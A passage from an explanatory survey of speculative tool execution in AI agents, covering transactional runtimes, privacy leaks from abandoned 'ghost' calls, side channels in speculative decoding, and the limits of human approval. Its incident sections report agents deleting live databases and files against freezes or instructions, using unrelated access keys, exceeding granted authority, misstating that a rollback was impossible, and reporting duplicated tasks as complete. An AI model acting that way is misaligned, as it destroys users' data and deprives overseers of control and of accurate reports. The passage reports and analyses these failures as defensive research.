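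The two older methods matched Atomix because the researchers had set them up specifically to handle email. In a separate test, try-confirm-cancel ran with its default setup, which covered only database records, and leaked the email of every losing branch. Mohammadi and colleagues report in their main text that the lock-and-log method did too, but their detailed results show no leaks for it.

The Atomix paper argues that Atomix takes less code to extend. A new tool needs about 17 lines, compared with 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for locks and a log. But Atomix also needs more fixed code, 500 lines compared with 115 and 168. For the 20 tools in the prototype, the totals are about 840 lines for Atomix, 1,115 for try-confirm-cancel and 768 for locks and a log. By these figures, Atomix needs less code than locks and a log only from about 26 tools onwards.

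### Recovering from faults

Atomix has no clear advantage over checkpoint replay in finishing tasks when tools fail. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 30 retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and made 30 percent of tool calls fail. The agent finished 57 percent of the tasks cleanly with Atomix and 53 percent with checkpoint replay, a difference of one task. In a larger comparison with 10 percent of calls failing, Atomix succeeded in 67 of 114 runs and checkpoint replay in 61. Chance could explain either difference.

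Both methods retry failed work, and the methods that didn't do this well finished at most 7 percent of tasks at the higher fault rate. For a task that only changes recoverable state, a simple checkpoint seems about as good as Atomix.

Atomix and checkpoint replay differ when a task also includes an irreversible action. In another test, four simulated agents changed the same two orders and then sent confirmations, again with 30 percent faults. With Atomix, 65 percent of runs ended without conflicting changes, outdated writes, leaked confirmations or duplicates, compared with 25 percent for checkpoint replay. Three other methods, including try-confirm-cancel, came within three percentage points of Atomix.

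### Wrong labels and missing adapters

Atomix enforces whatever labels the adapters supply, even if they are wrong. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool, Atomix no longer held its messages, and 300 of the 500 unwanted ones were sent. In a second test with a wrong effect class, 17 of 200 irreversible actions leaked. A wrong label causes this harm only when a transaction aborts, so an operator might not notice the mistake for a long time.

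When an adapter's scope was too narrow, so that Atomix missed some of the resources a call touched, 66 of 200 trials ended in conflicting changes. When the adapter had no compensation, 35 of 200 trials left effects behind, though Atomix raised an alert. Too broad a scope caused no errors and only made transactions wait for each other more often, so it is the safer choice when a developer isn't sure what a tool touches.

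The orchestrator also has to move the frontiers correctly. When it moved a frontier too early, transactions committed out of order in all 200 trials, and when it never moved the frontier, all 200 transactions stayed blocked.

Atomix can't control a call that doesn't go through an adapter, such as an email sent by a script that the agent runs in a terminal. Cordon is stricter. It either rejects tools that can't describe their effects or records them as violations, and it blocks commands from accessing the network by default.

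The check for outdated reads has a similar gap. Atomix gives each resource a version number and, in the published algorithm, raises it when one of its own transactions commits. If another customer buys the last seat directly from the airline, the number stays the same and the check misses the sale. Version checks can also be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent has read as approved for release. An audit update raises the snapshot's version but leaves it approved, and a version check would stop the release anyway. For the Lisbon trip, such a false alarm would mean cancelling a valid reservation and then trying to get it back.

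None of these checks tests whether an action makes sense. In one test, Atomix committed all 22 invalid actions it received, but it rejected all 22 after Mohammadi and colleagues added a check of the actions' content before the commit. Enforcing an airline's rule that the user must say yes would also need a content check, since the frontier only establishes that earlier work has finished.

### What others see before an abort

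While a call waits inside Atomix, nobody outside can see it. But Atomix runs reversible calls immediately, so others can see their effects until the abort. As with the seat held by a saga, branch A's reservation keeps other customers from booking the seat until Atomix cancels it.

Compensation can also fail. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30 percent of compensations fail in a run of 600 transactions, and 43 of the transactions left effects that hadn't been undone. Atomix correctly identified all 43. In a comparable run without Atomix's tracking, the runtime wrongly reported 36 transactions as clean. An accurate record gives the operator a list of the effects that still need attention.

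### When the reply gets lost

Holding a call until the commit point prevents it from being sent too early. But once the runtime sends the call, the reply may never arrive, and then the runtime can't tell whether the service acted on the request. If the runtime tries again, Dana might get two emails or the card might be charged twice.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on simulated services with faults like this. When the agent could immediately check whether its request had worked, the strongest models almost always did so, and they duplicated an action in 0.5 percent of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, so the agent tried again, and duplicates appeared in 56 percent of runs.

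Li proves that an agent can't rely on look-ups alone to decide whether to retry a request, so better models won't solve this problem. Suppose a payment request times out. The network may have lost it, or it may arrive in two hours. Until it arrives, every look-up returns the same result in both cases. An agent that would retry within an hour if the request were lost will therefore also retry if it is only delayed, and the customer will pay twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

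Some payment services accept unique request IDs, which remove the dilemma if the agent reuses the same ID when it retries. When Li let every simulated service accept such IDs, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the ID off its first attempt or changed it for the retry. Agents rarely noticed their mistakes, and reported completing the task in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate.

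Without such an ID, a runtime has to risk either repeating a call or omitting it. After a crash, Cordon resends a message that it may already have sent only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the case for audit or compensation. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) relies on a receiver that removes duplicates. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues compared eight recent systems and studies on recovery for agents and concluded that none removes the need to reconcile effects already released to outside services.

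### Two irreversible actions

Suppose the trip needs a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable hotel room, and either is useless without the other. Atomix can hold both purchases until the user agrees, but then has to release them one after the other. If the airline accepts and the hotel keeps refusing, the user is left with a partial commit, having paid for a flight without a room.

Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which purchase went through. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no runtime above the tools can prevent one purchase from going through without the other, because each service would have to guarantee that it can complete its part before either makes its part final. Ordinary web services and mail servers don't offer that guarantee.

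They add that only commit protocols on the services' side would remove the problem, but even try-confirm-cancel leaves a small gap. If the airline and the hotel both offered holds, the software could secure both before paying for either. It would still have to send two confirmations, and the hotel's hold might expire after the airline had confirmed. Pardon and Pautasso suggest that the software should refuse to start confirming if a hold is close to expiring, and repeat a confirmation if a crash interrupts it. If one service has confirmed and the other's hold has lapsed, they leave it to a person to sort out.

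## What does an abandoned call reveal even if it changes nothing?

An abandoned call may need no refund or cancellation, but the company that received it still has a record of it. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of a tenant who asks, "What's the penalty for breaking my lease early?"

A cautious agent would look up the law and answer. A speculative one sends three calls within a quarter of a second:

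1. a web search for tenants' rights and the penalty for ending a lease
2. a web search for available apartments nearby
3. a request to a loan service for current personal loan rates

The agent uses only the first result, so the tenant gets an ordinary answer about lease penalties and never learns of the other two calls. But the search company has a record of someone looking for an apartment, and the loan company has a record of someone pricing a loan. If the calls carry the tenant's account or network address, both companies may be able to identify the tenant.

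The tenant mentioned neither apartments nor loans. The agent guessed that both might come up next, and it may be wrong. A tenant who was only curious about the contract would look to these companies like someone about to move and short of money.

### Issued and committed calls

Mohammadi and colleagues define the issued trace, $S$, as the record of every call the runtime sent, and the committed trace, $C$, as the record of the calls it went on to use. In the lease example, $S$ has three calls and $C$ has one, and the other two are ghost calls.

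Outsiders usually see only part of either list. The search company sees the text of two searches, and the loan company sees one request. An internet provider may see only which servers the runtime contacted, when, and how much data passed between them. If $O_i(S)$ is the part of the issued trace that observer $i$ can see, the extra exposure caused by speculation is

$$\Delta_i = O_i(S) \setminus O_i(C)$$

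Here $O_i(C)$ is what the observer would have seen if the runtime had never speculated, and the backslash means "leaving out". $\Delta_i$ is the apartment search for the search company and the loan request for the loan company, which would have received nothing without speculation.

A correct guess can also add to $\Delta_i$, but only slightly. The company receives the same request it would have received anyway, but earlier, which matters only to an observer that records times.

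A request can reveal information through its destination as well as its text. A query sent to a hospital's cancer database reveals a topic even if the query is empty. The size, order and timing of a series of calls may also reveal a topic.

Mohammadi and colleagues derive two propositions from these definitions. The first is that if an observer keeps what it receives, nothing the runtime does after the commit point can remove a ghost call from that observer's records. Rollback, refunds and cleaning up the agent's own logs therefore don't protect privacy. The runtime could ask the loan company to delete the request, but the company would have to agree, and it might already have used the information.

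A read-only call can still disclose information. All three calls in the lease example only read data, so Hooper and colleagues' read-write gate would let them all run early.

### Five decisions at issue time

Mohammadi and colleagues' prototype therefore checks each call before it leaves the runtime. A monitor examines the sensitivity of the inputs, the call's destination, and the agent's estimate of how likely it is to need the result. It then makes one of five decisions, shown here with the lease example.

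| Decision | What the runtime does | What the outside company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Sends the search for lease penalties unchanged | The full query |
| Rewrite | Replaces the apartment search with a more general one | A vaguer query |
| Substitute locally | Looks up loan rates in a copy it already holds | Nothing |
| Defer | Holds the apartment search until the agent chooses it | Nothing, unless the agent does choose it |
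| Block | Refuses the loan request because the service isn't on an approved list | Nothing |

The monitor first blocks unapproved tools and destinations. It then defers speculative calls that the agent probably won't need, which in the paper's example policy means any call with an estimated probability below 0.7. Next it rewrites sensitive inputs, and uses a local substitute if the policy requires one. The operator can also set a limit on sensitive calls, such as five per task, and any further ones have to wait. If a label is missing, the monitor defers or blocks the call.

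Each protection has a drawback. Deferring a call loses the time saved by starting it early. Rewriting a call may make the result too vague to use. For the Lisbon trip, a general search for flights to Portugal would hide the date, but the results might leave out the evening flight. A local substitute may not exist, and one that does may be incomplete. A saved timetable, for example, can show which flights run on Friday but not which have seats left.

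Browsers already apply an issue-time rule of this kind when they load pages before the user clicks. According to MDN's *Speculation Rules API*, a reference page for web developers, a browser loads another site's page early only if the user has no cookies for that site. Cookies are small files that let a site recognise a visitor, so this rule keeps sites from tracking people through pages they never open. In the more careful version in WHATWG's HTML standard, the browser always sends the request without cookies, then discards the page if the user has cookies for that site. If the browser skipped the request instead, the site that asked for the early load might infer that the user had cookies for the other site.

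An agent could search the public web in the same anonymous way, but it couldn't look up the user's booking that way, because the airline needs to know whose booking to return.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that their monitor keeps forbidden information out of $\Delta_i$ if every call and log entry passes through the monitor, the labels are correct, and rewritten calls and substitutes leave out what they are supposed to.

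The first condition is easy to break by accident. In one test, an observer who saw only the runtime's own log, with each input cut to about 20 characters, still identified the user's topic 24 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for an observer who saw everything the tool providers saw. An operator that sends such logs to an outside monitoring company could disclose the topic even if the monitor stopped the ghost call.

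### What an observer could infer

To measure the leak, the researchers gave each task a hidden sensitive topic, such as a health, legal or financial problem. The language model Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the observer, received the calls as the tool providers would have seen them and picked the topic from a list. The researchers report recovery, the share of topics it got right.

They ran three main tests:

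- With a fixed plan, the agent always committed the same calls for a given task, so only the ghost calls differed. There were 30 tasks, and speculation raised the number of calls that providers saw from about one per task to four.
- With a live planner, a language model planned the same 30 tasks and proposed the speculative calls itself, usually about eight per task. It went on to use only 18 percent of them.
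- In the replay, the researchers recorded the model's guesses on 150 tasks and applied every rule to the same recorded guesses.

| Rule | Fixed plan | Live planner | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speculation | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Speculation without controls | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Read-only tools only | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| List of approved tools | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Scrubbing after the commit | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
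| Deferring unlikely calls | None given | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Rewriting | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Local substitution | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time in the first two tests and less than 1 percent of the time in the replay, which had 150 possible topics.

With a fixed plan, three extra calls per task more than doubled recovery. Scrubbing after the commit couldn't have helped, because the providers already had the calls. The read-only rule failed because searches and look-ups reveal the most about what a user has in mind. In the replay, the rule did slightly worse than no control. That difference was statistically significant on its own, but the researchers compared eleven rules with uncontrolled speculation, so one such result could be chance.

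A runtime that edits a call before sending it can still leak information if it removes the wrong thing. The researchers also tried deleting personal details from free text before sending it, but with the live planner, recovery fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. A search about breaking a lease reveals its topic even without a name or phone number. In a small test on nine tasks, the observer identified every topic from the tools' names and inputs, five from the names and destinations, and three from the names alone.

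### How much of the leak comes from speculation?

With the live planner, the gap between 0.49 and the near-zero scores for rewriting and local substitution overstates what ghost calls reveal, because recovery was still 0.34 without any speculation. Rewriting and local substitution scored below 0.34 because, in these tests, they also changed calls that the agent went on to use. An agent that never speculates could get about two thirds of their benefit.

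The remaining difference, between 0.34 and 0.49, is uncertain because the 95 percent intervals overlap. In the replay, recovery was 0.080 without speculation and 0.104 with it, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Another test, on 30 tasks about health, employment and finance, showed a clearer gap, from 0.067 to 0.256. When a model plans its own calls, speculation probably reveals more than running without it, but the increase is smaller than the fixed-plan results suggest.

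The size of the leak also depends on how freely the runtime guesses. This planner abandoned more than 80 percent of its speculative calls. A runtime that made one guess per turn and got 80 percent right, like the best small model that Nichols and colleagues tested, would abandon one call every five turns.

The researchers generated the tasks from templates on sensitive topics, so the observer could assume that there was something to find. They partly addressed this with 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks. Most of the 66 had no sensitive topic, and the observer could answer "none". With uncontrolled speculation, the observer recovered 75 percent of the sensitive topics, but it also named a sensitive topic for 33 percent of the neutral tasks. A false inference about someone's health or debts could be as unwelcome to them as a true one.

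The automatic labeller was poor. Mohammadi and colleagues checked it on 394 calls against labels from Claude Opus 4.7, using a score that is 1 for perfect labelling. It scored 0.59 for destinations, 0.45 for the type of effect and only 0.10 for the sensitivity of inputs, because it labelled every input "intent-revealing" regardless of content. This doesn't affect the ranking of the rules, since all of them used the same labels. But rewriting did well with a labeller that treated everything as sensitive. A more selective labeller would leave more useful queries intact but sometimes miss a sensitive query. When the researchers hid 20 percent of the sensitive labels in the replay, recovery under rewriting was 0.06, still about half the score without controls.

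The time savings were modest. In live web searches, speculation cut the median time from 8.39 to 7.94 seconds, or 5.4 percent. With at least three speculative calls running at once, it saved 12.3 percent, and with rewriting it saved 11.3 percent. In both cases the user gained roughly half a second. Local substitution saved 9.6 percent in the second setting but was slightly slower than no speculation in the first.

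The protections had little visible effect on the quality of the work. A language model judged between 77 and 83 percent of tasks successful under each rule, and the differences were too small to show that any rule did better than another.

### Ordinary calls also leak

Even if $\Delta_i$ were zero, an agent could still reveal a great deal, because outsiders can also see the calls it needs. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs entirely on the user's device. If the user asks about the weather at their doctor's office, the agent sends the office's coordinates to a weather company.

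Several harmless queries can reveal more together than any of them does alone. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents that read a company's private documents and also searched the web. A second model saw only the web searches and tried to work out what was in the documents. In one example, an agent ran two searches about a grocer's online traffic growth in 2020, then a third search, on another subject, that included the figure 15 percent. None of the searches stated the growth rate, but an observer could infer it from all three.

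A small open model leaked private information in 34.0 percent of runs. Gurung and colleagues trained it with a penalty for revealing searches, which cut leakage to 6.5 percent of runs and raised accuracy from 48.7 to 58.1 percent. Training it only to answer correctly had made the leakage worse. They didn't study speculation, but each abandoned call would give someone observing the searches one more piece of information.

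Observers who can't read the queries may also learn a lot. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) recovered more than 73 percent of the function and subject matter of users' prompts from the sites an agent visited and the timing of the visits. Mohammadi and colleagues, however, found that the servers' names, packet sizes and timings alone gave an observer 0.04 recovery, about the same as guessing.

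The difference is probably due to the traffic. Mohammadi and colleagues' tools contacted few servers whose names hinted at a topic, while the agents in the other study visited 70 to 140 sites per request. A visit to a clinic's site is revealing even when encryption hides the page. Jeong and colleagues also note that dozens of those visits added little or nothing to the final report. The agent chose these visits, so they weren't ghost calls, but they exposed the user for just as little benefit.

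### Shared drafts and speculative decoding

Speculation can also expose one user's information to another user of the same service. *SPECMEM* drafts tool calls from similar earlier requests. In a test where all users shared one store of past calls, 14 to 68 percent of the drafts prepared for a user came from someone else's history, and the share rose as the users' tasks became more alike.

The main model still checks each draft, so this figure shows where the drafts came from and doesn't mean that users could read each other's data. But if the runtime ran a draft before the check, a tool provider might receive one user's details in a call made for another. Keeping a separate store for each user removes the problem with very little loss of speed. The model accepted an average of 19.9 tokens per draft with separate stores and 20.1 with a shared one. The users were simulated, so the rate in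 a real service could be quite different.

SPECMEM's drafts rely on speculative decoding, a way to generate text faster. A method that needs little compute drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The service can send several tokens together when the draft is right, but sends only one when it is wrong. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet, so an eavesdropper can use the sizes to infer which guesses succeeded.

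Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, showed that an observer can use this pattern to identify a question. They tested four speculative methods on 50 known questions about illnesses. With little randomness in the model's answers, the observer identified the right question 78 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent by guessing. One of the tests used a server more than 1,500 miles away. When the observer had studied only reworded versions of the questions, its best accuracy ranged from 19 to 40 percent across the three methods tested. More randomness also reduced accuracy, which fell from 78 to 24 percent on the distant server at the highest setting.

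Some methods draft from a store of existing text, and Wei and colleagues found that a user could learn parts of that text by observing which guesses succeeded. They recommend filling such stores only with public data. To protect against eavesdroppers, the service can make every packet the same size, which left the observer doing no better than chance but multiplied the data in each packet by 230. Random padding added less data but gave weaker protection. The service can also send text in larger batches, though the user then waits longer between batches.

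Response times leak information in a similar way. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) identified the topic of conversations on open-source systems with more than 90 percent precision by measuring when encrypted responses sped up or slowed down. They could also tell specific messages apart on the versions of ChatGPT and Claude in use at the time.

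### The comparison with Spectre

Mohammadi and colleagues cite Spectre as a precedent, and the two leaks are alike in basic ways. In both, the system correctly discards a wrong guess but leaves a trace it can't take back, which is a cache line for the processor and a company's records for the agent. Both leaks also come from treating reads as safe to run early.

A Spectre attacker has to infer a secret from small differences in timing, whereas a ghost call arrives at the observer's own server, often with the user's topic written in the query. Speculative decoding is closer to Spectre, since the eavesdropper has to infer information from packet sizes.

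An agent's actions can reveal private facts to an observer who isn't trying to learn them. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents that read a private fact on one website and then did a task on another. In one scenario, agents found in a membership list that the user was a trade union's minutes secretary, then registered the user for a community event. They could register the user through the union or without naming an organisation. The user had told them not to share personal details, but agents that had read the list chose the union option in 90.3 percent of sessions. Across all 20 scenarios, agents gave away the private fact in 61.1 percent of sessions. The second website used no tricks or hidden instructions and needed only an ordinary access log. These were committed actions, so an agent that never speculates would leak in the same way.

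The leaks also expose different information. Spectre can expose whatever the victim program is allowed to read, including passwords and encryption keys unrelated to its current task. The ghost calls in Mohammadi and colleagues' tests exposed what the agent guessed about the user and any details it put into the query.

This makes the leak easier to stop at its source in an agent than in a processor. Chip designers have to look for every trace that speculative work might leave. An agent's runtime sends the calls, so it can check each one first and prevent a leak to the provider by not sending it.

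The biggest difference is who controls the guess. Kocher and colleagues describe an attacker who first trains the processor to guess wrongly, and so chooses what the victim reads. The observer in *Ghost Tool Calls* can't influence the agent's guesses and receives only what the agent happens to send. It is much less dangerous than a Spectre attacker because it can't ask for a particular secret, but it needs no skill and no access to the user's machine.

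Outsiders can sometimes steer speculation in software, though. WHATWG warns website developers about early loading on pages where users can post links. A malicious user could post a link to the site's sign-out address, and other people's browsers might load it early and sign them out. Agents also read text written by strangers, and their guesses about the next call depend on what they read. Mohammadi and colleagues didn't test an observer who plants such text, so their results don't show how much more a provider could learn by influencing the guesses.

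## When is a guard worth its cost, and which mistakes does it miss?

Holding a call back until the commit point loses time whenever the runtime's guess was right, but running it early does harm whenever the guess was wrong. Whether the delay or the harm is worse depends on the call.

### The break-even rule

Let $B$ be the benefit of starting a call early on a correct guess, $H$ the harm from a wrong one, and $p$ the chance that the guess is right. Compared with waiting, acting early gains on average

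$$pB - (1-p)H$$

This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

Suppose, with invented amounts, that a correctly guessed flight search saves time worth 1 cent and a wrong one wastes 0.1 cent of computing. Guessing is then worthwhile if more than 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent, of guesses are correct. Even GPT-4.1-mini's unaided guesses in Li and colleagues' tests would be accurate enough.

An early email to Dana might also save 1 cent, but a wrong one might cost $5 in confusion and rearranged plans. Sending early therefore pays off only if the guess is right more than 500/501 of the time, or about 99.8 percent. SPORK's guesses on research questions had the right inputs 97.5 percent of the time at best. At that accuracy, sending emails early would lose about 11.5 cents per email on average.

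Holding an email costs at most 1 cent, so a guard could delay 500 correct emails without costing more than one wrong email would. The agent can also reduce this cost by writing the email early, so that the runtime only has to delay sending it.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on the true value of $p$, and a confidence score may be a poor substitute, as the similarity scores in the *SPECMEM* experiment were. To establish that guesses are 99.8 percent accurate, a developer would need about 1,500 guesses without an error, by the $3/n$ estimate, and would have to repeat the test after changing the model or the tools. Even then, an outsider might make the agent's guesses worse by planting text for it to read.

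$H$ is also hard to estimate. If a search reveals that a tenant may be about to move, and the tenant would pay 10 cents to keep that private, the threshold for the search rises from 9 to 91 percent. Rare disasters can also raise $H$. If one wrong email in 1,000 did an extra $5,000 of harm, the average harm per wrong email would double to $10.

The harm may also fall on someone who gains nothing from the speculation, as when the user saves a few seconds but Dana has to rearrange her day. Correcting a mistake can add to the harm. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, discusses an agent-run café that often sent suppliers several emails marked "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel mistaken orders. A developer who counted only the café's losses would set $H$ too low.

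### Waiting, or speculating only on reads

A developer can avoid these estimates by not speculating at all. The runtime then makes no ghost calls and has no wrong guesses to undo, so nobody has to build or maintain code to handle them. Often the user would barely notice the added delay. Speculation saved less than half a second in Mohammadi and colleagues' live web searches, and nobody is waiting for an agent that works overnight.

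Guards cause delay, which is sometimes substantial. At TomasuLLM's average speed-up on SWE-bench, a ten-hour coding job would take about 7.6 hours. In Hooper and colleagues' simulated conversations, one small model answered in 1.2 seconds instead of 2.7, a difference that matters in speech.

Speculating only on reads keeps much of the saving, as the side-effect gate did in the *SPECMEM* simulation. If the labels are right, the runtime can't charge a card or delete a file on a wrong guess, and an operator can explain the policy in a sentence. But the ghost calls still reveal information about the user to remote services. An operator could limit speculation to reads that stay on the user's own machine, but would lose the time saved on web searches and other remote calls.

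### Asking a person

Another policy requires a person to approve every irreversible action. The user knows things that aren't in any label, such as whether Dana already has the new arrival time. A person can also stop a wrong action that the agent itself chose, which a runtime can't catch by comparing a guess with the agent's choice. The runtime must still hold the call until the person answers, so this policy is a commit guard in which a person gives the confirmation.

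A guard that asks people for approval uses up their attention, which is limited. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented, which suggests they looked harder at plans.

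Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is fairly direct evidence of approval fatigue. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

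Anthropic published these results to support making its automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Willison points out that the check let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Some people avoid approval prompts. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make an informed decision.

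Better approval prompts can help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and asks to send the report to the auditor. An ordinary approval prompt doesn't reveal the problem, because the recipient and the file name both look fine.

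In one study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions across four kinds of approval prompt. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55 percent of unsafe requests. With a prompt that restated the user's instruction and explained how earlier steps had led to the request, they approved 24 percent. The median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from showing the relevant facts at all, and the extra benefit of organising them well was uncertain. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably be less alert.

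People may also approve things they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaches and spent 142 seconds on the decisions.

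Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40 percent, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. Not every yes was a mistake, since someone might welcome being offered insurance. Yan therefore separates what the task authorises from what the user would like.

These results allow a rough estimate of when approval is worth the trouble. Let $A$ be the cost of the person's attention, $c$ the share of wrong actions that the person catches, and $q$ the share of actions that are wrong. If the person never rejects a correct action, approval pays when

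$$q > \frac{A}{cH}$$

Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action. If a second of attention is worth 1 cent, $A$ is 8 cents. For the $5 email, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of mistakes is worth asking if more than about 3 percent of emails are wrong. If fatigue reduces the catch rate to 13.6 percent, the threshold rises to about 12 percent. But if a wrong deletion would do $10,000 of harm, the tired reviewer is worth asking even when only one deletion in 17,000 is wrong.

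It therefore makes sense for agents to ask rarely, and about the actions that could do the most damage. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, and warn more strongly when recovery would be difficult. But agents can also ask too rarely. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures users encountered when delegating work, agents took consequential or hard-to-reverse actions without asking in 276 cases and asked unnecessarily in 81. The real gap may be smaller, because people have less reason to report an unnecessary question than a deleted file.

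### Chosen, permitted and wise

Approval can cover more than whether the agent meant to make a call. A call can pass any one of three checks and fail the others:

| Check | Question | How the Lisbon trip could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Has the agent decided to make this exact call? | The runtime books the morning flight on a guess, and the agent picks the evening one |
| Permitted | Has the user authorised the action? | The agent books the evening flight before the user says yes |
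| Wise | Will the action serve the user without undue harm to anyone? | The user agrees to delete the old booking file but needs it to claim money back |

A guard against wrong guesses checks only whether the agent actually chose the call, so it releases any call the agent chose, even a bad one. A perfect predictor wouldn't help, because it would predict the agent's bad choices too.

The second check is harder than it looks, because a password or access key shows only what an agent can do. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of test runs by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name, which may belong to someone else.

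An early version of Anthropic's automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent.

No commit rule can make the third check, because the answer depends on what the action will do in the world and what people want. A runtime can include rules about an action's content, as Atomix does, but someone has to think of them beforehand. Otherwise a person or another model has to judge the action, and either can be wrong.

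### Deletions that agents chose

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the database belonged to a demonstration app but contained real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

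The published accounts describe commands that the agent itself chose, and none mentions speculation. The deletion passed the first check and failed the second. Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and live use. It responded by separating the development and live databases and working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Either measure would probably have prevented the deletion, but a guard that waited only for the agent's decision would have allowed it.

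Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of a similar case in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

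Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the test environment. That was a guess about what a call it had chosen would do, whereas a speculative runtime guesses which call will come next. Neither company's account mentions speculation.

Several ordinary safeguards were missing. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a deletion made on the company's website could be undone for 48 hours, but one requested directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both, which moves the commit point to two days after the request. The key also gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway offered no narrower kind, while Abdelwahab says it did but hadn't made the choice obvious.

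Railway eventually recovered the data, but this couldn't undo the disruption that Saturday, when customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

An instruction to wait for approval is also a weak guard if it exists only in the conversation. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete or archive, but to do nothing until told to. It began clearing the inbox anyway, and Yue couldn't stop it from a phone. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue attributes the agent's mistake to the loss of the instruction during compaction, when the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits.

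SmarterArticles reports that when Yue asked about the instruction, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, and an agent's account of its own mistake isn't reliable evidence of the cause. Either way, a runtime that stored the rule outside the conversation and held every deletion until Yue approved it would have protected the inbox.

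Later deletions show why recovery shouldn't depend on the agent. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes during a task that involved renumbering pages. The professor recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which the agent couldn't reach. It also describes a September case in which a user told Claude Code to change only a test copy, but it deleted about 48,000 real files. The cause was reportedly a Windows directory junction, a folder that links to another location. A speculative runtime's scratch copy could fail the same way.

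### Messages nobody wanted

In December 2025 Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, was furious to receive a thank-you email from an AI agent, according to Willison's *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025). The agent belonged to AI Village, a public experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals. The agents' goal that day was to perform random acts of kindness.

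According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents took this to mean "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Again, nothing suggests that speculation was involved. The agents had chosen to send the emails, and their operators had given them a goal broad enough to allow it, so the emails failed only the third check.

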